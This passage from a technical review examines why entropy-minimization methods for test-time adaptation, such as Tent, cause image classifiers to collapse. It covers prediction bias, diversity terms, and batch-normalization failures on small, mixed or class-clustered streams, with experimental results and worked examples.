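They used ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise at severity 3 and split them into one set for adaptation and another for measuring accuracy. They ran Tent for 1,000 updates. With all the images in the adaptation set, accuracy on the held-out set rose by 12.38 points. Removing the images that the model initially classified correctly reduced the gain to 10.50 points. When they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten predictions, accuracy still rose by 7.88 points.

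About 85% of the gain remained when every initial label was wrong. The removed images, 45% of the set, were the ones the simple explanation depends on most. Their entropy averaged 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the full set, so the remaining images averaged about 3.65.

The gradient suggests one way those images could help. For an image with entropy 3.65, the threshold e^(−H) is about 0.026, so a step raises the score of every class with a probability above 2.6%. If the true class ranks second or third, its score may well rise too. This is less likely when the true class is outside the top ten, which fits the smaller gain in that test.

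The labels also change as the model adapts. Press and colleagues found that more predictions flip during adaptation when the model's initial accuracy is lower. They could estimate accuracy on 23 unlabelled datasets from these flips, weighted by initial confidence, with an average error of 5.75 points. An image that starts with the wrong label may therefore have the right one after a few hundred updates.

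Chen and colleagues ran a harsher version of the removal test and got a different result. They adapted five networks only on images that each had misclassified, at severity 5 and one image at a time, then tested them on the full sets. None of the networks used batch normalization, so none could benefit from new batch statistics. Tent's accuracy averaged 21.7%, compared with 29.0% without adaptation, and was lower than the unadapted network's in 15 of the 20 combinations of network and corruption family.

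| ViT-Base accuracy (%) | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 8.1 | 28.4 |
| Tent, all images | 28.8 | 51.7 |
| Tent, only misclassified images | 0.2 | 42.9 |

Without the correctly classified images, the transformer kept more than half of its gain on blur, much as in the 2024 experiment, but collapsed on noise. Correct initial labels are therefore not needed for every improvement, but they can prevent a collapse under severe shift.

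### Clusters that drift away from the training data

If correct labels don't explain most of the gain, something else has to. Press and colleagues looked at embeddings, the lists of features that the network passes to its last layer. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 updates, on three collections of corrupted ImageNet images, and limited the analysis to 16 broad classes. They made two measurements:

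- The Silhouette score measures how tightly the test embeddings form separate clusters.
- The shift distance matches each cluster's centre to the average embedding of a class of clean images, and then averages the distances between the matched pairs.

Accuracy first rose and later fell. The clusters tightened during both phases in more than 98% of cases. During the rise, they stayed near the clean-image averages, and datasets whose Silhouette score increased more also gained more accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). During the fall, the clusters moved away from those averages, and accuracy dropped more when shift distance increased more (a correlation of −0.79 with the change in accuracy).

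The way entropy minimization moves features may explain why it can both correct errors and cause them. Noise blurs the groups of features that the network learned, and minimizing entropy tightens them again. Images near the edge of a group can move into it even if they were first labeled incorrectly. But the loss has no term that keeps a group where it was in training, and the last layer's weights still correspond to the old positions. If a group tightens in the wrong place, hundreds of images can get the same wrong label.

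The evidence is correlational. The researchers defined the two phases by whether accuracy rose or fell, and didn't hold the clusters in place to test whether that preserved accuracy. Long adaptation could both move the clusters and damage the model in some other way.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, studied the same relationship for individual images and then tried to change it. ("Neural collapse" is an unrelated term for the tidy geometry that features take on late in ordinary training.) They measured the distance between an image's features h and the last-layer weights w_j of each class, after scaling both to length 1:

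d_j = ‖ h/‖h‖ − w_j/‖w_j‖ ‖

In ordinary training, the distance between an image's features and the correct class's weights shrinks toward zero. When the network misclassifies a corrupted image, the features are far from the correct class's weights and closer to those of the predicted class.

Little can be inferred about the cause from that finding alone. The score for a class is the dot product of h and w_j, so the predicted class will nearly always be the closest one, and the finding is mostly another way of saying that the image was misclassified. It is more informative that the gap between the two distances widens as the corruption gets more severe.

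Their remedy adds a loss that pulls features toward the weights of likely classes, which it selects by distance and probability. On ImageNet-C, adding this alignment loss to plain entropy minimization raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 51.1% to 54.8%. The full method, which also filters and weights the images, reached 66.5%, compared with 53.2% without the alignment loss. The loss therefore helped more when combined with filtering and weighting. The method also kept features closer to the correct class weights than Tent did. But the researchers made that comparison on Gaussian noise, where Tent improved the transformer's accuracy from 34.9% to 51.9%, so it doesn't show that misalignment causes collapse. Snow would have been a better test, since Tent's accuracy fell to 17.3% there, below the source model's 22.2%.

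### The gradient spike

In 2023, Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with group normalization, using shuffled ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, and recorded the model's gradients. At noise severity 3, the model worked well and the gradient's norm, or overall size, stayed within a steady range. At severity 5, the norm jumped as the model began to collapse, then fell almost to zero as the model came to predict a single class for every input.

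The fall follows from the entropy gradient, because p_k (log p_k + H) is close to zero for every class once every image has a top probability near 1. This also makes the collapse hard to undo, because further entropy minimization hardly changes the weights.

The jump needs another explanation. In the two-class case, the push on a score never exceeds 0.22, so a very large gradient must come partly from scores that respond strongly to the weights. Niu and colleagues attributed the collapse to certain noisy images with large gradients, and tested this in several ways on streams of images sorted by class.

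Capping the gradient was the most direct test of whether a few oversized steps cause collapse. On shot noise, a low cap prevented ViT-Base from collapsing but left it barely better than the source model. With a higher cap, it still collapsed. Oversized steps are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, since many moderate steps also led to collapse.

They had more success with a filter that skips images with an entropy above 2.76, which removes some of those with large gradients. They combined it with sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient at nearby weights where the entropy is higher. This favours regions where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. As a last resort, the method restores the source parameters when average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

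| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, fog | ViT-Base, shot noise | ViT-Base, snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.6 | 6.7 | 15.8 |
| Entropy minimization | 2.6 | 1.9 | 10.1 |
| With the filter | 2.4 | 35.7 | 13.3 |
| With the filter and sharpness-aware steps | 49.3 | 47.6 | 19.7 |
| With restoring as well | 49.0 | 47.6 | 49.1 |

High-entropy images seem to be a main cause of collapse on shot noise, where filtering them out prevented most of the damage. The filter had no effect on fog, and the model needed restoring on snow. The spike is a useful sign that collapse has begun, but these results don't support the idea that one type of harmful image causes collapse in every condition.

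### What entropy leaves undetermined

Entropy depends only on the differences between scores. The scores (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give the same probabilities, and so the same entropy of 0.83. A quantity called energy does differ between them:

E = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

The energy is −2.41 for the first set of scores and −12.41 for the second. In *Rethinking Entropy in Test-Time Adaptation*, Park, Won and colleagues treat low energy as a sign that an input is typical of the data the model has learned. Entropy and energy are related by H = −Σ_c p_c z_c − E. As entropy approaches zero, energy approaches minus the top score, whatever that score is. A model can therefore become certain about an image without the image becoming more typical by this measure.

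They also argue that entropy minimization needs an extra signal to reach zero entropy. An evenly split prediction is one example, because its entropy gradient is zero. Their method, ReTTA, adds an energy-based loss and a cross-entropy loss toward the predicted class. It outperformed earlier entropy-based and energy-based methods under several kinds of shift. These results support the combination, but they don't show that neglecting energy causes collapse. The cross-entropy loss also amounts to ordinary hard pseudo-labeling, which can reinforce a wrong class.

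*Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) compares the gradients of energy and entropy. The energy gradient for score k is −p_k, so a descent step raises every score in proportion to its probability. The entropy gradient has an additional factor, log p_k + H, so a descent step lowers the scores of unlikely classes and widens the gaps between scores. This factor seems to be the "confidence-amplifying multiplier" that the paper attributes to entropy. The paper's energy-based method became better calibrated as adaptation went on, which supports the link between entropy minimization and overconfidence. However, a model can be badly overconfident and still predict more than one class, so this link doesn't fully explain collapse either.

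### ZeroSiam's two branches

ZeroSiam changes the loss itself and gives stronger evidence about cause. The method makes two predictions from the same features. The target branch sends them straight to the last layer, and the software treats its output as a constant. The online branch first passes them through an extra linear layer, the predictor, which initially leaves them unchanged. The loss is

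L = H(p_online) + D(p_online, p_target)

where D is a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions and is zero when they match. At the first step the branches agree, so the gradient for the network's own parameters is the same as Tent's. As the predictor changes, the online branch can become more confident than the target, and D then pulls it back.

If both branches gave truck a probability of 1 for every image, both terms of the loss would be zero, so Chen and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they write that this design rules out constant answers as minima. The protection more likely comes from how the model's parameters change during training. Their theorem is about those changes, and they conclude that under its assumptions the online branch's entropy stays above some positive value.

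On ViT-Base with a class-ordered stream, Tent had an accuracy of 47.3% and ZeroSiam 64.1%. Freezing the predictor in its initial state, so that the two branches always agree, turns ZeroSiam back into Tent. Replacing the predictor with a fixed, slightly random layer gave 60.7%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having two branches that differ, even when the predictor learns nothing. This weakens the paper's other explanation, that the predictor learns the shortcuts and so keeps them out of the rest of the network. Training the predictor added only 3.4 points, although the predictor changed more on streams with greater class imbalance.

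When adapting only on misclassified images, ZeroSiam also averaged 52.0%, compared with 21.7% for Tent. Both methods started from the same networks and the same wrong predictions, so those predictions were not enough to cause collapse without a loss that let them spread. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) places the root cause in a skew toward certain classes that distribution shift creates before the first update.

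## How a skewed class distribution grows during adaptation

A slice of breast tissue looks different when another hospital stains and scans it, even though the disease is the same. If a classifier was trained on images from one hospital, switching to another's can shift the features of all samples in roughly the same direction. The classifier still uses its old decision boundary, where the scores for "normal" and "tumour" are equal. Healthy samples may then move deeper into the "normal" region, while many tumour samples cross into it. Nearly all the errors are then tumour samples classified as "normal", with too few opposite errors to offset them, so the classifier predicts "normal" too often. This skew in the predicted class distribution is called prediction bias, and it exists before the classifier has made any update.

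Tent keeps the last layer fixed, so it can only move the features and can't correct the skew by moving the boundary. Its loss falls when the features move farther from the boundary on the side they are already on.

Research on models that never adapt also links skewed predictions to low accuracy. Deng, Suh and colleagues argued in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) that an accurate model's predictions are both confident and spread across the classes. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), Deng, Tu and colleagues tested whether these two properties could be used to estimate accuracy without labels. Measures that combined both generally did better than measures of either one alone, but they may be less reliable when the true classes are severely unbalanced.

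### Class shares before and after adaptation

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* compares the share of predictions in each class before and after adaptation. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 with group normalization on tissue images from one hospital, then used entropy minimization to adapt it to images from two other hospitals. They also adapted an ImageNet classifier to noise and to fog. They measured all the shares on images not used for adaptation.

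| Predicted class | True share | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal", hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| "Normal", hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| "Christmas stocking", moderate noise | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| "Geyser", severe fog | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Before its first update, the classifier at hospital 5 labelled 15% of the samples "tumour" when 50.4% were tumours, so it missed at least 70% of the tumours. After adaptation it missed all of them. The researchers suggest that fog makes photographs look like geysers, which would explain why a quarter of the foggy images were labelled "geyser" before adaptation.

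At hospital 4, the same procedure reduced the excess of "normal" predictions from 13 points to less than 3. Entropy minimization can therefore shrink a skew as well as enlarge it.

### An illustration with one shared offset

A small calculation, offered as an illustration and not a published theorem, suggests what might determine which of the two outcomes occurs. It generalises the earlier example of five trucks and five cars, in which training changes only the offset b. Half the inputs now have a margin of +a and belong to one class, and half have a margin of −a and belong to the other.

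With the earlier formula for the push, f(m) = p(1 − p)m, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the average push on b is

½ [f(a + b) − f(a − b)]

For a small offset, this is approximately b f′(a), where

f′(a) = p(1 − p) [1 − a tanh(a/2)]

When a tanh(a/2) is below 1, or a is below about 1.54, the push has the same sign as the offset b, so the offset grows and the balanced state is unstable. Above that threshold, the push opposes the offset and the balanced state is locally stable.

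The stability is only local, because the entropy still approaches zero if b becomes large enough to give every input the same label. The last column below gives the offset at which the push reverses and starts to drive b towards that outcome.

| a | Top-class probability at b = 0 | a tanh(a/2) | A small offset | Offset that leads to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | grows | any |
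| 2 | 0.88 | 1.52 | shrinks | above 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.72 | shrinks | above 2.94 |

Suppose a is 2 and a shift moves b to 1.7. The margins, b + a and b − a, are then +3.7 and −0.3, so every label is still correct and each class receives half of the labels. But the average probability of the first class has risen to 70%, and further entropy-minimization steps will assign every input to that class. Averaging the probabilities therefore reveals the skew before it appears in the label counts.

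Distribution shift can cause trouble in this model by shrinking the margins or moving the offset away from zero. After a mild shift, the margins stay large and the offset small, so entropy minimization restores the balance, as it did at hospital 4. After a severe shift, the margins may be too small or the offset too large for recovery, which would fit hospital 5 and the fog. Unlike the model, a real network can also widen its margins as it updates, so a classifier that starts below the threshold of 1.54 might rise above it before the skew grows much.

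### Root cause or early sign

The researchers call prediction bias the root cause of collapse. Their strongest evidence is a method that counteracts it, DSBR, short for Distribution Shift Bias Reduction. DSBR keeps Tent's entropy loss but multiplies each image's loss by

1 / (K P_k)

where K is the number of classes and P_k is a running estimate of the share of images that the model assigns to the predicted class k. With the initial shares at hospital 5, a sample labelled "normal" would have a weight of 0.59 and one labelled "tumour" a weight of 3.33. Each class would then have the same total weight in the loss.

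Over all 20 pairs of hospitals, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 87.4% for the source model, 87.9% for Tent and 96.5% for DSBR. Tent still fell to about 50%, which is chance, on many pairs, while DSBR did not collapse on any. On severely corrupted ImageNet images, accuracy was 31.4% without adaptation, 32.2% with Tent and 48.8% with DSBR. On images corrupted with fog, DSBR started with the same skewed predictions as Tent but had spread them across the classes by about the 400th batch.

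DSBR also restored classes that had almost vanished from the predictions. The researchers tracked ten ImageNet classes that the source model rarely or never predicted. For eight of them, DSBR's final predicted share was closer to the true share than Tent's was. Garden spiders, for example, made up 0.16% of the images. Their predicted share was 0.00% at first, 0.10% after Tent and 0.15% after DSBR.

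Another result from the hospital images is consistent with a displaced boundary. In a random pair of one tumour and one normal sample, the source model gave the tumour sample the higher tumour score 97.0% of the time on average. This measure doesn't depend on where the boundary is. DSBR raised it only to 98.8%, although it raised accuracy by nine points. So the scores still separated the classes well on average, and many of the errors came from where the model placed the boundary. The ranking result suggests that displacement mattered more in most of these transfers than the merging of the classes' feature clusters that the researchers describe.

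The skew is more than an early sign of collapse, because counteracting it during adaptation prevented collapse, but the evidence does not show that it is the root cause. Tent and DSBR started from the same skewed model and ended differently, so the initial skew was not enough to cause collapse. The before-and-after table has only four cases, and in the two that collapsed the source model was also making many errors, so the effect of skew is hard to separate from that of low accuracy. In the illustration, a balanced but uncertain classifier can also collapse after a chance disturbance, so a skewed start is not necessary there.

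The study also tested whether a few images with very large gradients start the collapse, as Niu and colleagues had proposed. The researchers ranked the images by gradient size before any update and adapted a fresh model to each part of the ranking. Results were about equal across the ranking, both where adaptation worked and where it failed. Images with unusually large initial gradients are therefore not necessary for collapse, although the test doesn't cover gradients that become large later. The researchers think Niu and colleagues' filter helps because it removes high-entropy images, which lie near the boundary, as do many of the images that have crossed it.

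### The same pattern in vision-language models

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, found a similar sequence in models such as CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short text naming each class. Corruption made the features of different images more alike. On CIFAR-10, their average cosine similarity rose from 0.79 on clean data to 0.92 under Gaussian noise. If all images have nearly the same features, the model assigns them all to the class whose text features are closest.

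Tent then collapsed on six of the seven models tested. On the CIFAR-10-C corruptions where it collapsed, the most-predicted class received an average of 61% to 96% of the images, depending on the model, although its true share was 10%.

Kang and Guo also prove that if every image in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−L), where L is the batch's average entropy. This follows because a prediction with entropy H gives its top class a probability of at least e^(−H). The class's average probability must therefore be at least about 61% when L is 0.5, and at least 90% when L is 0.1.

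The proof covers only the last stage of a collapse, because it assumes that all the images already have the same top class. Before adaptation, CLIP correctly classified an average of 43.7% of the images under the corruptions where it later collapsed, compared with the 10% it would have got right by giving every image the same label.

### The effective number of predicted classes

The share of the most-predicted class ignores how the other predictions are distributed. The effective number of predicted classes takes the whole distribution into account:

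C_eff = exp(−Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c)

Here p̄_c is the average probability of class c over a window of recent images. C_eff is the same effective count as e^H, but computed from the average prediction instead of a single one.

A low C_eff can be correct. In the earlier example of 80 cars, 15 trucks and 5 bicycles, the true counts give a C_eff of 1.85. The classifiers' label counts give 2.71 for the source model, 1.53 for model A and 2.76 for model B. Model A has the lowest C_eff but is the most accurate, while model B has the highest and is the least accurate. C_eff therefore has to be compared with the value for the true class distribution, or at least with its own earlier values under similar traffic.

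Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, tracked this number for a vision transformer that learned from a moving-average teacher. In their runs, error tended to rise as the effective number fell. The effective number fell slowly on a balanced stream and sharply on an unbalanced stream with fast adaptation. Because class balance and adaptation speed both changed between those runs, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

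Another of their experiments kept the class balance fixed and varied the speed of adaptation. For each ImageNet-C corruption, 50 classes had 100 images each and the other 950 had one each, so the 50 common classes made up 84% of the images. The effective number of classes in this true distribution is about 124. The common classes changed with each corruption. The researchers set the speed through the learning rate, which was 20 times higher at high speed than at low, and the teacher's averaging factor.

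They also tested a method called SCALAR, which adjusts the teacher's targets so that each class gets a chosen share of the total probability over the latest 1,024 predictions. Suppose the teacher gives two images probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) for truck and car. To give the classes equal shares, SCALAR divides each class's probabilities by their total, 1.5 for truck and 0.5 for car, and then rescales each image's probabilities to add up to one. The targets become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.33, 0.67), which changes the second image's target from truck to car. Repeating the steps brings the shares closer to equal.

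| Average error on the stream (%) | High speed | Medium speed | Low speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 86.8 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
| SCALAR, equal class shares | 48.1 | 42.9 | 49.1 |
| SCALAR, true class shares | 46.1 | 42.5 | 48.2 |

Judged by its later error on clean images, the model without balancing collapsed in two of three runs at high update speed and in none at the other speeds. The stream was equally skewed in every run, so the skew alone did not cause the collapse. Fast updates probably let the model reinforce the skew before predictions on later images could counter it.

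SCALAR's targets are also sharper than the teacher's original ones, so sharpening might have explained the improvement. Amar and Lindenbaum tested this by sharpening the targets without balancing them. At high speed, the average error was 90.7% and two of three runs collapsed. With only three runs per method, these averages are imprecise, but they suggest that balancing prevented the collapse.

### Diversity terms

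A diversity term counteracts skew through the loss. It subtracts the entropy of the batch's average prediction, which is highest when the classes have equal average probabilities:

L = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) − H(p̄)

where B is the number of images in the batch. The classifier now lowers its loss by being confident about each image while spreading its predictions across the classes. If every image is confidently a truck, both terms are zero. A confident, even split between trucks and cars gives −0.69, so the constant answer no longer minimises the loss.

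In the shared-offset illustration, adding this term changes the push for small b to

−p(1 − p) t (a − t) b, where t = tanh(a/2)

Because t is less than a for every positive a, the push always opposes the offset, and the unstable region below 1.54 disappears. However, the correction becomes very weak when the margins are small. At a = 0.2, it is about a twentieth as strong as at a = 1.

Kang and Guo prove a more general version of this weakness. If all the predictions in a batch are identical, the average of their entropies equals the entropy of their average, so the loss is zero whichever classes have the highest probability. A diversity term may therefore fail when corruption has made the images' features almost identical. Kang and Guo's method adds a term that still has an effect in that case, because it pulls the average prediction towards a reference distribution.

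The model's average output can't serve as the reference because it contains the skew. On CIFAR-10-C, CLIP's accuracy was 79.6% when the reference was the true class distribution and 68.0% when it was the model's average prediction. The method's own reference, which uses only the order in which the model ranks the classes for each image, gave 79.5%. But the method smooths this reference so strongly that the largest class share can be only about 1.17 times the smallest. The reference is therefore nearly uniform, and the test set has equal class sizes, so the 79.5% result doesn't show that the method could follow an unbalanced stream.

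Preventing collapse is also not enough to adapt the model. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 65.4% when Kang and Guo removed the terms that reward confidence and diversity but kept the pull towards the reference.

### When the true classes are unbalanced

If both images in the truck-and-car example were really trucks, balancing would have made a correct target wrong. Balancing can do the same harm across a whole stream. At low speed, where the model was stable anyway, SCALAR with equal class shares raised the average error from 47.5% to 49.1%.

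The harm was greater when most classes never appeared. Amar and Lindenbaum tested a stream with images from only 50 of the 1,000 classes, so a target that gave every class an equal share put 95% of its probability on absent classes. They added SCALAR to EATA, an entropy method that selects confident and varied images for its updates, and ran the stream five times without resetting the model.

| Error in the fifth pass (%) | Slow adaptation | Fast adaptation |
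|---|---|---|
| EATA alone | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| EATA with equal class shares | 48.7 | 52.9 |
| EATA with the true class shares | 42.6 | 37.3 |

When adaptation was slow, EATA learned to concentrate on the classes that were present, and equal targets interfered with this. When adaptation was fast, EATA without targets collapsed in one of two runs, and adding even badly wrong targets gave better results.

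The shared-offset illustration suggests why a push towards equal class shares can help even when the true shares are unequal. Suppose 80% of the inputs belong to the first class. At b = 0, the net push towards that class is (0.8 − 0.2) f(a), so the imbalance moves the offset. With a = 3, the offset settles at about 1.33 and every label stays correct, but with a = 2 no such resting point exists and the model collapses, although the same margins would be stable with balanced classes. A push towards equal shares counters the offset's movement.

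DSBR has a similar problem when images of one class arrive together. On such a stream, a vision transformer reached 53.0% accuracy with Tent. With DSBR, it reached 42.2% when the running class shares covered roughly the last ten batches and 56.2% when they covered about a hundred. With the shorter memory, a class that happens to be common for a few batches looks over-predicted, so DSBR reduces the weight of its images even if their labels are right. Such streams also distort batch normalization, but the networks tested did not use it.

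Under severe class imbalance, DSBR raised the transformer's balanced accuracy from 39.8% to 54.0%, compared with 45.7% for Tent. Balanced accuracy counts every class equally however many images it has, so a loss in the common classes could affect far more images than the score suggests.

Some methods estimate the class shares from the model's predictions. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) corrects the scores using a running average of predicted class frequencies, but still assumes that the true classes are nearly equal in size. Ma and colleagues avoid that assumption by using running averages of the model's own probabilities to discourage often-predicted classes. With this method, a ResNet-50 on a continual ImageNet-C stream reached 37.5%, compared with 31.2% for Tent and 31.5% for the source model. However, these averages also come from the adapting model, so they may absorb some of its bias.

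The predictions alone may not show whether a skew is an error. If 85% of the samples at hospital 5 had really been healthy, the source model's initial class shares would have been correct, and a method that forced them towards 50% would have produced false tumour diagnoses.

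## How normalization statistics become wrong

A batch-normalization layer centres and scales each image's values using statistics from the whole batch. The other images in the batch can therefore cause a wrong prediction, even if the classifier's weights never change.

Suppose one channel of the road camera's classifier averages +1 for trucks and −1 for cars, with a variance of 1 within each class. The training images were half trucks and half cars, so the training mean μ is 0 and the training variance is 2 (1 within the classes plus 1 from the gap between them). The rest of the network labels an image "truck" if its normalized value is above zero. If the values in each class follow a normal distribution, this rule is right for 84% of images.

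### Why fresh statistics help

If fog changes every image in the same way, multiplying the channel's value by a positive number a and adding b, the batch's mean becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation becomes aσ. Normalizing with these new statistics gives

[(ax + b) − (aμ + b)] / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ

which is the value the layer would have produced in clear weather. Suppose fog halves the values and adds 3, so that trucks average 3.5 and cars 2.5. With the stored mean of 0, the classifier labels practically every car "truck". With the batch's own mean of 3, the two classes are on opposite sides of zero again.

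The cancellation works only if the batch's mean is close to the mean for all foggy images. This requires a large enough batch, one kind of weather, and the same mix of classes as in training. Real corruptions also don't affect every image equally, so the benefit varies. In experiments by Sójka and colleagues, recomputing the statistics while keeping the weights fixed raised accuracy from 56.5% to 79.2% on one pass of CIFAR-10-C. On DomainNet-126, where a classifier trained on photographs had to label sketches, paintings and clip art, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 54.5%.

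### Small batches

In the one-channel example, the mean of n randomly chosen images has a standard error of √(2/n), which is 0.18 for a batch of 64 and 0.45 for a batch of 10. A third of ten-image batches would misplace the boundary by more than 0.45, and the average truck is only 1 away from it.

When Sójka and colleagues reduced the batch from 64 images to 10, their fixed-weights classifier lost between three and five points of accuracy on each of their five long test streams. On ImageNet-R, its accuracy fell from 39.6% to 36.2%, the same as the source model's. On DomainNet-126, it fell from 54.4% to 49.6%, about five points below the source model's.

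When batch normalization computes a channel's mean from a single value, subtracting that mean always gives zero. A convolutional layer also averages over the positions in an image, so with a batch of one it keeps the pattern within the channel but loses the channel's overall level. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a batch-normalized ResNet-50, one image at a time, and got 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, which is chance for 1,000 classes, compared with 18.0% for the source model. Tent's gradient steps may have contributed to that failure. But the same network worked at batch size one with test-time training, which learns from a side task such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Niu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the method's use of many altered copies of each image, which together form a batch.

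### Mixed conditions

A server might classify images from several cameras at once, some in fog and some in the dark. Suppose fog adds 3 to the channel and darkness subtracts 3. The batch's mean is then 0, so subtracting it corrects neither shift. Foggy trucks average 4 and foggy cars 2, while trucks at night average −2 and cars at night −4. The classifier therefore labels nearly everything in fog "truck" and nearly everything at night "car", and is right about 51% of the time. A larger batch wouldn't help, because it would only estimate the same mean more precisely.

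Niu and colleagues adapted a batch-normalized ResNet-50 to the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, both one at a time and in a shuffled mixture. The model was always less accurate on the mixture, whether it adapted with Tent or with test-time training, and at moderate as well as high severity.

### Batches of one class

The average truck has a value of +1, which normalizes to 0.71 in a balanced batch. In a batch that contains only trucks, the mean is also +1, so centring moves the average truck to 0, which is on the boundary. The classifier then labels half the trucks "car".

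| Trucks in the batch | Batch mean | Trucks labelled correctly | Cars labelled correctly | All images labelled correctly | Images labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 66% | 95% | 71% | 54% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | none present | 50% | 50% |

The last column stays close to 50% whatever the true mix is. This is the opposite of the skew that entropy minimization can amplify, and it is harder to detect because an operator watching the predicted class distribution would see nothing unusual while accuracy fell to chance.

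*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) measured the damage in a ResNet-18 with batches of 64. The experiment drew class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how strongly images of the same class cluster in the stream. Recomputing the statistics cut the source model's error from 42.3% to 21.6% on shuffled CIFAR-10-C images, but raised it to 73.4% on the clustered stream.

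Tent's error on the clustered stream was 76.4%. Gradient steps added only three points, so most of the damage was present without any training. Larger batches reduced the error because they contained more classes, but a live system would have to wait longer to fill them.

### Running averages

Averaging the statistics over several batches should help if the classes in those batches vary. The usual update is

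μ ← (1 − m) μ + m μ_batch

where m is called the momentum. If the running mean starts at 0 and then receives n batches of trucks, each with a mean of 1, it reaches 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With a momentum of 0.1, 20 batches move it 88% of the way to the truck average. The table assumes that the layer updates its mean before the classifier predicts.

| Truck-only batches so far | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
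| Running mean, momentum 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Trucks labelled correctly | 82% | 72% | 64% | 55% |
| Running mean, momentum 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Trucks labelled correctly | 84% | 83% | 82% | 79% |

The running mean delays the error but makes it last longer. When balanced traffic returns, a layer that recomputes its mean for each batch recovers at once, while a running mean with a momentum of 0.1 takes about seven batches to lose half its error. A momentum of 0.01 protects better against a convoy of trucks, but after a real change in the weather, the running mean needs 69 batches to move halfway to the new mean.

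Gong and colleagues tested ONDA, an earlier method that updates running statistics without training the weights. On the clustered CIFAR-10-C stream, its error was 63.6%, ten points lower than with fresh statistics but still far above the source model's. Running statistics are more useful for small, shuffled batches. With ten images per batch, Sójka and colleagues got 77.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from running statistics and 75.1% from fresh ones. With 64 images, fresh statistics were slightly better, at 79.1% against 77.9%.

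### What carries over between batches

Tent doesn't carry its normalization statistics over from one batch to the next, but it does keep its changes to the scale and shift parameters. Sójka and colleagues report results for both Tent and a classifier that uses the same kind of statistics with fixed weights, on shuffled streams with 64 images per batch.

| Average accuracy (%) | New statistics only, one pass | New statistics only, 20 passes | Tent, one pass | Tent, 20 passes |
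|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 79.2 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 20.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 31.4 | 31.4 | 37.3 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.7 | 39.6 | 42.6 | 36.4 |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.5 | 54.4 | 58.0 | 18.4 |

The fixed-weights classifier's performance stays steady, as it did on the repeated driving scenes, so Tent's decline must come from the parameters it trains. On the clustered streams of Gong and colleagues, by contrast, the normalization statistics reduce performance immediately, and training adds little further harm.

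Normalization statistics that are recomputed for each batch can still contribute to lasting errors if the classifier also learns from its own predictions. After a batch containing only trucks, the classifier computes new statistics for the next batch but keeps the weight changes caused by the wrong labels.

### NOTE, LAME and RoTTA

In 2022 and 2023, three research groups published methods for streams in which images of the same class arrive close together. One of these methods, NOTE (Gong and colleagues), changes the normalization layer so that it doesn't depend on the batch. The layer keeps its stored mean if an image's own channel mean is within four standard errors of it. Otherwise, the layer moves the mean toward the image's, but only by the amount beyond four standard errors.

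If a channel has 64 positions and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 1/√64 = 0.125 and the threshold is 0.5. The layer makes no correction for an image whose channel mean is 0.3 above the stored mean. If fog raises the channel mean to 1.7 above the stored mean, the layer adds 1.2 to the stored mean when normalizing that image. It corrects the variance in a similar way.

This layer alone had an error of 24.6% on CIFAR-10-C whether the stream was shuffled or clustered, because it treats each image separately. NOTE also keeps a memory of 64 past images, spread over time and balanced by predicted class. It uses them to update the stored statistics with a momentum of 0.01 and to take entropy-minimization steps. With the memory, the error fell to 20.1% on the shuffled stream and 21.1% on the clustered one. The source model must be trained with this layer in place, so an operator can't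 simply add NOTE to an existing classifier.

LAME, by Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, freezes the whole classifier and corrects only its output probabilities. For image i and class k, it repeats the update

r_ik ∝ q_ik exp(Σ_j w_ij r_jk)

until the values settle. Here q is the source model's prediction, r is the corrected one, and w_ij measures how similar the features of images i and j are. Suppose the source model gives an image probabilities of 0.45 for truck and 0.55 for car. If the image has three neighbours with a similarity of 1, each with a probability of 0.8 for truck, one update raises its own probability of truck to 0.83.

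Clustering makes this correction more useful because neighbouring images are more likely to share a class. LAME raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on three such streams, two of them made from video. It did not improve accuracy on shuffled streams with balanced classes. LAME carries nothing over to the next batch, so it cannot accumulate errors.

Boudiaf and colleagues also showed that entropy can be a poor warning sign of collapse. When they ran entropy minimization on a class-ordered stream at three learning rates, the entropy curves looked unremarkable in every case, but accuracy collapsed at two of the rates.

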